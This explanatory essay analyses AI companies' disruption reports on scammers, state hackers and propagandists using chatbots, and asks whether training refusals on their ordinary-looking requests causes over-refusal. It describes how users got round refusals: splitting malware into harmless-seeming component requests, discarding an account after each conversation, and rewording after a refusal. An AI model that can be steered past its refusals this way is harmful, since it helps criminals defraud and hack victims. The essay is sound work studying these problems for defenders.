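# Ordinary requests from confirmed malicious users, and the cost of training AI models to refuse them

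## What investigators' labels say, and what refusal training does with them

Companies that run AI chatbots employ investigators to find the spies, scammers and propagandists among their users. The investigators ban the accounts, and the companies publish some of the cases in disruption reports, which describe the users and what they did. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began its series in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google, which makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish similar reports. The reports cover threat actors, meaning people or groups that use a service for crime, espionage, covert propaganda or similar harm. Some of what threat actors ask for is plainly malicious, and models often refuse it. Much of the rest is ordinary translation, debugging, editing and research.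 After reading through such a user's history, a company has to decide what to do about the ordinary requests. One option is to train the model to refuse similar requests in future.

Suppose an exporter in Lahore asks a chatbot to translate a short, polite email into English. The email thanks a customer for their interest and proposes a call on Thursday. A worker in a Cambodian scam compound makes the same request with the same email, which is meant for someone the compound intends to rob. A rule that uses only the text must either translate both emails or refuse both. This example is hypothetical but similar to a real case. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a cluster of banned accounts, apparently in Cambodia, whose users were translating short comments between Urdu and English for a fraudulent job scheme.

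OpenAI calls this area the "gray zone" and places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in it, without giving a figure. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that malicious users most often use language models for the same things as standard users, namely research and troubleshooting. In this report, a request is "benign-looking" if its text, read together with the rest of the conversation, gives no sign of harmful purpose, whoever sent it.

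### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection means finding an account to investigate. Leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Sometimes another company supplies one. WhatsApp officials tipped OpenAI off about a scam network in the Cambodian city of Poipet, the news site The Record reported. In another case, OpenAI got a lead when scammers sent their opening pitch in bulk to American phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

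Investigators then read the account's activity to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it. The company bans the account and makes any changes to its safeguards that the case suggests. Some cases also lead to a briefing for governments or other companies, or to a public report.

Investigators usually need more than one prompt to confirm that a user is malicious. In one espionage case, OpenAI noted that somebody had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) rests partly on matches between text that ChatGPT had generated and posts by likely fake accounts on X, and partly on a report the users had uploaded about setting up accounts that would evade detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February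 2026) describes a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, then soon afterwards targeted the same accounts in a phishing campaign. Occasionally, users admit what they are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions people in a romance-scam network who identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by asking ChatGPT for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer".

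Much of the supporting evidence would be useless on its own. In another case from that report, the users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, kept mainland Chinese business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Many innocent people do all of this. These details counted as evidence because the same accounts were asking about US persons and the locations of federal buildings, and were drafting emails from a consultancy that purported to be in Hong Kong, where people typically write in traditional characters.

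Investigators can also conclude that a user is malicious without learning who the user is. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts that were working on malware. Their habits fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the accounts to them. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged an Iranian propaganda effort consistent with the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm. Users' own documents can help investigators, who still need to check the claims in them. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* recounts that Russian operators banned at the same time had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, including ones they had played no part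 in.

Investigators can correctly tie an account to a scam and still misjudge the person using it. Crime groups in Southeast Asia recruit people with promises of legitimate jobs, then hold them through debt and coercion. OpenAI noted in its write-up of the Poipet network that the people conducting scams can themselves be victims.

The public sees only a selection of misuse cases. Anthropic describes those in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they are not typical misuse.

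### A label on the user

After closing a case, investigators may go back and mark the account's past activity as malicious. This retrospective harm label rests on registration details, outside tips, posts on other platforms and perhaps months of history. The model generally had only the conversation when the request came in.

So the label does not settle whether the model made a mistake. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but it did edit the same user's status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a scam centre in Myanmar that used ChatGPT to write fraudulent content and to assign desks and dormitory places to its staff. A developer who labels by account will give all of these requests the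 same label. Yet the refusal was right, and the dormitory request was probably fine to answer unless something else in the conversation revealed the scam. The status reports are harder to judge, because a document about running covert operations reveals a good deal about its author, and somebody would have to read the text to say whether the model should have declined.

Whether an answer was a mistake depends on the request and on what the model could see, so a reviewer has to reread the conversation without considering the verdict on the user. Google's analysts did roughly this with HONESTCUE, malware that sends a fixed prompt to Gemini and uses the returned code in an attack. They concluded that the prompt "is not malicious in its own right", and that people would be unlikely to call it malicious without the context of the malware.

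A retrospective label is still useful for choosing which conversations to reread. Some will contain requests that the model should have refused based on the text alone, and developers can justifiably train on those errors.

### Refusal training, and how it differs from a classifier

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers can give the model requests paired with refusals and adjust its internal parameters until it produces similar refusals, or they can score the model's own responses and reinforce refusal where they want it. Both methods change the model's parameters, and the model generalises to requests that resemble the ones in training. Developers want this generalisation because otherwise users could avoid a refusal by rephrasing the request. But it also produces over-refusal, which is a model's refusal of a request that it should have answered. For example,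 a model trained to decline requests for instructions on breaking into a computer may also decline to explain to a student how break-ins work.

Suppose a developer labels every request in a banned scam account's history as malicious, including the polite email, and trains a model to refuse them all. The model cannot learn to associate the refusal with the scam worker, because nothing in the text identifies the worker. It can only associate the refusal with features of the text, such as the request for translation, the courteous tone, or perhaps the use of Urdu. The developer could add many exporters' emails with translations as the correct response, but these would conflict with the refusals, and the model could not tell the two sets apart because their texts do not differ. If it learns to refuse such emails, it will refuse the exporter too. How much this matters overall depends on how many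 exporters there are for each scam worker.

A classifier here is a separate model that scores a request, or the draft answer to it, for signs of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the exchange, regardless of what the main model would have done. Engineers can move the threshold or retrain the classifier without changing the main model. To undo a trained refusal, they have to retrain the main model, which risks side effects on the rest of its behaviour. But a model with a trained refusal can do things a simple filter can't, such as decline one part of a task or ask what the material is for.

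None of these differences helps with the polite email. A classifier that scores only the email receives the same two identical texts as the main model, so moving the decision elsewhere helps only if it is then made with more information.

### Content, pattern and actor

Disinformation researchers had already worked through a version of this problem. Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) divides online deception campaigns into three parts: manipulative actors, who hide their identity and intentions; deceptive behaviour, meaning techniques that let a few people pass for many, such as networks of automated accounts; and harmful content, meaning the posts themselves. François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika, observed that anyone can see the content but few outsiders can see the actors or the behaviour. François thought this was probably why regulators had concentrated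 on content, and that they tended to exaggerate its role.

One of François's examples is Facebook's removal of 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019. Facebook said it removed them because the people behind them had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves, not because of what the accounts posted. Later analysis also found hate speech and doctored photographs in the material.

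Applied to chatbots, the scheme gives three levels at which a company can act. Content-level enforcement means deciding whether to answer a request based on its text, and includes trained refusals and classifiers that score single requests. Pattern-level enforcement means deciding based on behaviour across many requests, sessions or accounts. For example, one translated love letter is unremarkable, but it is suspicious if the same account sends near-identical declarations to dozens of strangers in a week. Actor-level enforcement means deciding based on who the user is, either by banning accounts or by giving verified users wider access.

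Content is a weaker guide for OpenAI than it was for Facebook. A Facebook post is public and is itself part of the harm, while a translated email does its damage later, in a messaging app that OpenAI cannot see. But François's concerns about relying on actors and behaviour instead still apply. Platforms hold nearly all the data on both, which makes their decisions hard for anyone else to check. François also asked how people caught by the rules in error would find out, and whether they could appeal.

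OpenAI's February 2026 report uses the same triad to explain why some operations reached more people than others. Some AI-generated posts from a single batch drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none, and OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

### What the companies do with their findings

All three companies say they use investigations to improve their safeguards, but they describe this differently. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its safety teams use relevant information from disruptions to improve threat modelling, detections, model policies and model behaviour. "Model behaviour" presumably includes what the models refuse, but the sentence appears in a paragraph about hacking cases, so it is unclear how far it applies to scams or propaganda. Anthropic lists classifiers, policies and product safeguards, but not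 training Claude itself. Its September 2026 report says it strengthened "safeguards" after each case, which could include training.

Google is the most explicit about changing its models in response to misuse. *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* states that the company strengthened both its security controls and its Gemini models. The full February 2026 report adds that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used what it had learned to strengthen "both classifiers and the model itself", so that the model could refuse to help with such attacks in future. Google repeats the claim almost word for word after a passage on influence operations, which describes largely research, content creation and localization. Read literally, this would mean teaching Gemini to refuse ordinary marketing work. It is more plausible that Google meant only recognisable propaganda,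 since the passage also mentions propaganda and a model might recognise some of it from the text, but the wording allows both readings.

None of these statements shows that a company trains refusals on benign-looking requests. They cover which parts of the system changed, but not the examples used to change them. A developer that trained only on overtly malicious requests could have made all of them. OpenAI's stated approach to the gray zone also suggests that it tries to avoid refusals there. It says it looks for patterns of threat-actor behaviour rather than isolated interactions, to avoid disrupting everyday users' work.

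OpenAI says that in the hacking cases its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, and that the rest of the activity generally involved otherwise innocuous ones. If both statements are true, refusal training based on those cases could correct little except the models' responses to requests they had been answering. The most likely candidates are borderline requests, such as those for code that helps a program avoid detection by security software. Such code has some legitimate uses, but far fewer than translating an email does.

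## What confirmed malicious actors asked chatbots to do

Ordinary requests have featured in disruption reports from the beginning. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced they had cut off five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI said the groups had mostly wanted to look up public information, translate text, find errors in code and get help with basic programming. In May, OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Michigan Public (2024) reported that operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, draw cartoons and debug code.

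The reports from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same requests. OpenAI's examples of the "gray zone" in October 2025 were translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. By then, Google had linked dozens of state-backed hacking operations to Gemini, according to SC Media's *OpenAI cracks down on malicious ChatGPT usage*. Google's analysts were still finding mostly requests of this kind in May 2026, although some attackers now have AI agents carry out longer parts of an intrusion.

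### Three kinds of request

How a model should respond depends on what the text reveals. Some requests are openly harmful, such as one for a program that secretly records what someone types. Others are for ordinary tasks but include material that reveals a harmful purpose, such as a request to proofread a document describing a campaign to harass dissidents. The rest are ordinary in both task and content, like the polite email from the scam compound. One account may send all three kinds in the same afternoon.

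A model can refuse openly harmful requests with little effect on other users. When the content of a request reveals its purpose, the model can use the content as evidence, although it can't always tell whether the user is committing a crime or is the target of one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers were using it to run them. Someone checking a suspicious message pastes in the scammer's own words, and the model can translate them and add a warning. The over-refusal problem comes from requests that are ordinary throughout, which give the model nothing to warn about.

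### Programming

The October 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking operator, apparently affiliated with criminal groups, who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers remotely. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, including a keylogger, which records a victim's keystrokes, and exploits, which take advantage of security flaws. So the operator mostly asked for components instead, which OpenAI thinks were assembled into malware elsewhere. OpenAI disabled the accounts and passed technical details to other companies. It found no evidence that the operator had gained anything unavailable from public sources.

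OpenAI describes the components as "not inherently malicious". That is fair for some of the operator's requests, such as help with generating passwords in bulk or automating job applications. It is less convincing for others on OpenAI's list, such as tools for hijacking a victim's clipboard and sending the contents elsewhere. The model should probably have refused prompts that described the tools that way, but the operator may have asked only how a program can read and change the clipboard, as many developers do. OpenAI doesn't quote the prompts, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

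Another Russian-speaking developer split the work into much smaller pieces. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025), this person signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the malware, and then abandoned it. One request was to debug a snippet of networking code. The developer released the finished program disguised as an add-on for video games, though OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely. Judging a request by the whole conversation, which is usually better than judging it by a single message, doesn't help when the conversation covers only one bug.

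The Korean-language accounts that OpenAI could not firmly attribute to North Korea also had narrow specialities. One might convert a browser extension from Chrome to Safari, while another configured a private network on a Windows server. One request was for a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store. Any small software company might need this kind of help, but the same cluster also drafted phishing emails posing as government bodies or financial firms and worked on scripts for extracting saved passwords from browsers. OpenAI placed "many" of the cluster's requests in the gray zone and disabled the accounts. Its report on the case mentions no specific refusal. The security company Trellix had linked similar activity to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in those attacks.

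Some hackers' requests had even less to do with hacking. The Hacker News reports that accounts associated with two Chinese state-backed groups asked how to build software packages for machines without an internet connection, and wanted advice on firewalls and name servers. These are routine system administration tasks, and hackers need to do them because they also run servers.

The clearest examples of entirely ordinary requests come from North Korean IT workers. They use false identities to get remote programming jobs at foreign companies and send their wages to the regime, in breach of international sanctions. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some of them were using Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work their employers assigned. OpenAI banned accounts over a similar scheme in February 2025, and its June 2025 report also covers deceptive employment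 schemes.

A model might detect something wrong while helping to invent a career history. Once the worker has the job, though, the requests are for ordinary work tasks, and a colleague with a genuine identity could send the same ones. Yet Anthropic concluded that this help let people hold technical jobs when they could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English. It banned the accounts and improved its tools for connecting the known signs of the scheme.

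### Scams

OpenAI found in October 2025 that most scammers' interactions with ChatGPT involved fairly simple tasks such as translation. The February 2026 report gives examples from two operations that very likely ran from Cambodia.

The people behind the first, which OpenAI named "False Witness", posed as lawyers who could recover money that victims had lost to earlier scams. They invented at least six law firms and charged fees in advance. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. A real lawyer with foreign clients could send many of the same requests. A few messages were more revealing because the supposed lawyers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes war crimes and does not recover money for scam victims.

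Some of the accounts also got ChatGPT to produce fake attorney registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Forging a professional credential is openly harmful or very close to it, so a developer could train a model to refuse without inconveniencing many honest people. The translations made up more of the activity, and the victims read them, but training a model to refuse requests like these would inconvenience many honest people. OpenAI banned the accounts. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms have warned the public about the scam, which may have cost individual victims thousands of dollars, judging by the scammers' own messages.

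"Date Bait" was a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Its social media advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff then took over and pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks" before they could meet anyone. The operation used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, update the website, analyse the accounts and generate daily reports. These reports gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. OpenAI's write-up mentions no refusals. The company banned a cluster of accounts and one customer that had built its own software on OpenAI's models. It thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but could not verify the scammers' figures.

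The daily reports are an ordinary task, and their content only barely reveals the scam. OpenAI compared the operation's structure to a sales programme, with departments called "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". If the scammers had written "expected final payment" instead of "kill", a report might have looked like any sales team's list of prospects. Training a model to refuse such reports would give scammers a reason to change their vocabulary, and they do respond to this kind of pressure. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scammers in Cambodia had begun telling ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after online discussions about them as a sign of AI writing.

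### Propaganda, recruitment and surveillance

ChatGPT refused to work on a plan against Japan's prime minister for the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, but that user mainly used the service to polish status reports. The editing was routine, but the reports made their purpose plain because they referred to thousands of fake accounts, false complaints meant to get dissidents' accounts suspended, and operators disguised as American immigration officials.

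The operators of a Chinese operation described in OpenAI's June 2026 report made all three kinds of request. They were probably staff of a private company with government clients. They asked for insults against the dissident Li Ying, and the models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. They also asked for edits to work reports about keeping fake social media accounts alive, and the content of those reports revealed what the operation was for. Finally, they had ChatGPT extract usernames, strip links out of text and format data for worksheets, which are ordinary office tasks.

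A second group of accounts in the same report asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT partly complied, giving about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

Other surveillance requests looked more like sales work. One Chinese operation, which claimed to send the security services live reports on protests in the West, used OpenAI's tools to debug code and write product descriptions for its monitoring software, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Another user asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of trips by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. The harm in that request is clear from the request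 itself. A third user, apparently also linked to a Chinese government entity, asked for a daily summary of breaking news relevant to China, including the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A journalist or a human rights group might well ask for the same summary, and refusing it would mean withholding news about Tiananmen.

OpenAI acknowledged the same difficulty with the purported Hong Kong consultancy that drafted emails to American officials. It wrote that the requests sometimes resembled plausible recruitment emails or legitimate software installation. One user asked for simple instructions for installing a face-swapping program, and ChatGPT supplied them from the program's public documentation. OpenAI suspected that the users were trying to recruit the officials as sources, but it could not establish that anyone had sent the emails.

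The most successful operations in these reports came to light in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". According to KJZZ, the Russians used ChatGPT more to write reports for their superiors than to produce fake material. In the reports to their superiors, they described impersonating an educational authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. News of one event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The operators also ran a think tank whose Latin American employees did not know who they were working for. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, adds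 that they spread fake audio clips in Ecuador and Bolivia.

The Iranians invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles under their names, and had it draft emails pitching the articles to editors. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles. Freelance journalists, particularly those who write in a second language, make the same requests all the time. Unless a conversation revealed that the author did not exist, it probably looked ordinary. The operators also generated batches of short comments about the war between the United States and Iran. The comments look much more like propaganda, but CNA reports that they typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts.

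So the harm a request leads to can be quite different from how harmful it looks. On a six-point scale of impact, where most operations score one or two, OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a five and the Iranian article-planting a four. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told reporters that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce writing that legitimate outlets would accept. That is some evidence against treating ordinary help as harmless. But Johnson notes that many of the planted articles attracted few comments or reactions, so the benefit was limited. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both operations, and none of the press reports mentions a refusal in either.

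### What happened after refusals

If a refused user can easily get the same help elsewhere, refusing prevents little harm but burdens innocent users just as much. The closest thing to a test of this is the plan against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. In mid-October 2025, before she took office, the user gave ChatGPT an outline with six elements, including a wave of negative comments, complaints to politicians in the name of foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. The model declined to advise on it, and the user did not reply. At the end of the month, the user came back and asked for edits to a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report closely followed the original outline but left out a section praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

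OpenAI then searched the web and found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several platforms. Its own models did not appear to have made them. The refusal hadn't stopped the campaign, though it may have slowed it or lowered its quality. The posts reached almost nobody. Most of those on X got no response, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. It is unclear whether another AI model gave the help that ChatGPT had refused. The user's reports mentioned experiments with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. But the outline was already fairly complete when ChatGPT refused the request, and the user's colleagues may have carried it out without another model's help.

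Several other operators used more than one company's models, apparently for different jobs. A pro-Russian operation in Africa asked ChatGPT to write prompts for generating images with Gemini. Another operation split its scripts into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT for a video prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers using ChatGPT to write phishing emails also asked it about automating the work with DeepSeek. None of these users is known to have switched because of a refusal, but they show that malicious users know about the alternatives and can use them.

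Some evidence, however, suggests that losing access to ChatGPT could hinder malicious users. The Chinese operators in the June 2026 report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, even though Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI said it could not determine why. If they thought ChatGPT was better, losing it would have made their work harder. The loss would probably matter most for difficult work and least for translation or simple research, which many services do well. Another Chinese influence operation asked ChatGPT to find niche forums and list common Tibetan names. OpenAI judged that the answers were much like a search engine's, and that AI had made the work more convenient but had not necessarily made the operators more capable.

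Refused users can also keep using the same model but change their requests, as the Russian-speaking malware developer did. The gray zone therefore exists partly because of earlier refusals. When a model refuses to write a keylogger, a determined user asks for the parts, and those requests look much more like other programmers' requests. Training the model to refuse them too would affect far more innocent people than the original refusal did, and the user could break the work into even smaller pieces.

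### What users revealed by asking

Malicious users reveal a lot about themselves to the company whose chatbot they use. In February 2025, OpenAI banned an account that had written both comments attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and Spanish-language articles criticizing the United States that ran in Latin American news outlets. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said the company could not have connected the comments with the articles without seeing how the user had used AI, according to Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways to to use American*.

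Routine paperwork was especially useful to investigators. According to Johnson, the Dark Clark operators wrote reports about pay scales and whom to hire and fire, which led investigators to conclude that the Russians were running the think tank rather than just observing or working for it. Linvill said these operators were using AI to save themselves work, as many people do, and that this had helped to get them caught. The status reports on "cyber special operations" led OpenAI to a website that published personal information about dissidents, and to a fake funeral announcement for a living dissident.

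OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. The operators had used ChatGPT to generate the posts and a dozen logos, and to summarize in Russian what was appearing on their Telegram channels, but not to write the articles. OpenAI might never have looked at the rest of the operation if the operators had done this work by hand.

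These discoveries support answering ordinary requests less than they first seem to, because a company receives what users type whether or not its model answers. Investigators could still have seen the pay scales, status reports and copied-in messages if the model had refused. But a refusal leaves them without generated text to search for online. In one Russian case, a user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, which tied those accounts to the operation.

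Repeated refusals might also drive users away, and the company would then no longer be able to observe them. The user with the plan against Takaichi came back after a refusal and described the campaign in detail, but that is only one case. Letting users continue can also harm victims. A translation that helps investigators understand a scam may also help the scammer take somebody's savings. OpenAI does not report how long the "False Witness" accounts were active before it banned them, so it is impossible to weigh what investigators learned against what victims lost.

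The information users reveal may also be false. According to CNA, the Iranian operators' internal reports used a misleading calculation of their social media success, possibly to impress whoever was paying.

### Selected cases and missing totals

The companies choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI described its October 2025 account of Chinese government-linked users as a "limited snapshot" based on a selection of its bans. The reports also quote very few prompts, so sorting requests into the three groups relies heavily on the companies' paraphrases. For example, when OpenAI writes that scammers translated messages, readers rarely see the messages and can't tell how many revealed a fraud and how many only confirmed an appointment.

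The reports rarely give totals. For instance, OpenAI reports that translation was the most common use in "False Witness", but not how common it was. It also did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the October 2026 operations. The case studies do not report how many other people sent similar requests in the same period, which is the figure a developer would most need before training a model to refuse such requests.

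Some of the likely biases in published cases work in opposite directions. Investigators are more likely to catch people who give themselves away by uploading a strategy document or giving their occupation as "scammer". They may never notice someone who only asks for polite translations, so published cases probably understate how much malicious use consists entirely of ordinary requests. But a company whose model has helped a criminal has a reason to describe the help as ordinary, and OpenAI regularly stresses in its write-ups of hacking cases that the models provided no new capabilities. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it without the prompts. A count of 832 banned accounts provides some of the missing numbers.

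## What a count of 832 banned accounts adds

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, is the only large published count of what banned users did with a chatbot. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the accounts were used to develop malware, and 84.4% were used to evade security defences in some way. These figures and the claim that malicious users mostly make ordinary requests could both be true, although they seem to conflict, because the figures are shares of accounts and the claim is about requests. For example, a user who asks for malware once and for routine debugging five hundred times is counted as a malware developer.

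### How Anthropic built the count

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it, and they don't say how many they left out. They picked out the attack methods in a written summary of each account's activity and matched them to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods run by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK has 14 broad categories called tactics, each a goal an attacker has, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. It lists techniques for achieving each tactic, such as phishing to get into a network.

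The accounts covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, with 13,873 observations in total. The study probably counted each technique about once per account, however many times the user asked for it, so the total is probably not a count of requests. The accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Those figures would be unlikely to be so close if the study had counted every request.

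Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. Up to 35 points depend on the user: how clear the malicious intent was, how skilled the user seemed, what threat intelligence indicated, and how the user tried to avoid detection. Claude graded skill based on the user's prompts and use of tools. Up to 35 more points depend on how far the model could enable the harm and which product the user had. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the programming interface (API) score highest because they make it easier to automate actions. The last 30 points depend on actual or potential consequences, which classifiers and investigators judged.

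Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so they could flag cases where one part was missing or unclear. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. This user has no malicious intent but still gets a score. The score therefore measures how much a case should concern defenders, not whether an attack will succeed or how suspicious the user's requests looked.

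### Why the claim about ordinary requests survives

The study's main figures for accounts are as follows.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Evading security defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security tools | 54.9% |
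| Moving between machines in a compromised network ("lateral movement") | 6.5% |

These figures qualify the claim, at least for hackers. Most of the accounts Anthropic banned went beyond translation, research and debugging at least once, which is what users in the case reports from OpenAI and Google mainly seem to want. If the purpose was clear from the text in only half of the accounts that developed malware, a model could have refused something from a third of all 832 accounts without refusing any ordinary requests.

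However, Anthropic banned these users for visible cyber misuse, so such misuse is unsurprisingly common among them. Keeping only the well-documented accounts probably exaggerates this further. The Russian-speaking developer who abandoned each ChatGPT account after using it for one small improvement would have left very little to classify in any one account. Anthropic could have banned many accounts like that without any of them qualifying for the study.

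ATT&CK also has no entries for ordinary work. If a hacker asks Claude to translate a status report or fix the layout of a web page, the request matches no technique and is left out of the data unless an investigator connects it to an attack.

Other ordinary requests may be in the data under the name of an attack, because investigators choose technique labels based on how they interpret the activity. The technique "Archive Collected Data" covers compressing stolen files before sending them out, but you can't tell from a request to compress a folder whose files are in it. The category for disguising files includes base64, a standard way of encoding data as text that programmers use for things like email attachments. Some labels are less likely to describe ordinary requests. For example, 30.3% of accounts used Claude for code that hides inside another program's running process, which few people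 outside security research and specialised programming would want.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches, analysed an earlier version of the same data with 793 accounts. It says users "researched or used" AI assistance for the techniques, so the count doesn't show that Claude helped every time.

Verizon's analysts also checked how many known hacking programs already use each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one known program or none. This doesn't support the claim about ordinary requests, since a technique can be common among hackers and rare among everyone else. It is more relevant to how much harm a refusal would prevent, because most of these users wanted help with things that existing tools can do. However, Verizon thinks AI lets less skilled people do them and speeds up the work.

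Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network, yet its share of the breaches in Verizon's own data has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that better English may not be enough to fool more organisations. But its breach data ended in October 2025 and did not cover fraud against individuals, where good translation may matter more.

The count of 832 accounts excludes scams and influence operations, where ordinary language work is most prominent. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic ran pro-Russian content through a local radio station. The operator had Claude write job descriptions and score articles by the station's staff, and most of the content looked like the work of a regular local journalist. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led to security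 action against them, the operator switched to citing anonymous sources. Little of this activity would match anything in ATT&CK.

### What separated high-risk accounts from the rest

Investigators often judge hackers by their skill and the range of their methods, but neither was a good guide to an account's risk score. Guru and colleagues took technical skill out of the score before comparing the two, to avoid partly comparing skill with itself. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, and for the number of techniques it was 0.27. Squaring these figures shows that skill could account for about 8% of the variation in scores, and the number of techniques about 7%.

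The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Users of the chat interface, the API and coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which is surprising because the formula awards points for using the API or a coding agent. Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, so using an agent did little to distinguish one account from another.

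A better indicator was whether users wanted help inside a network they had already broken into. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of any technique. Logging in to other machines remotely, extracting stored passwords and archiving collected data were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as overall. Evading defences and targeted phishing were about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts.

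The scoring method probably creates some of the link between lateral movement and higher scores, because it awards points for harmful consequences, and a user moving through a victim's network has usually caused some already. Guru and colleagues corrected for circularity when they tested skill, but their averages for lateral movement use the full score. The gap is also less than ten points out of 100, which is fairly modest for the strongest marker in the data.

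Even so, the pattern makes it hard for a developer to decide what to refuse. A model has a reasonable chance of recognising a request for help writing malware, but users at every level of risk commonly did such preparatory work. Several activities associated with higher risk, such as connecting to another machine, listing a system's user accounts and archiving files, look like what IT staff do every day. A model may not be able to tell from a request whose network is involved. Extracting stored passwords is more suspicious, although professional security testers do it with the owner's permission. According to the study, the highest-risk users often appear ordinary in the type and number of techniques they use.

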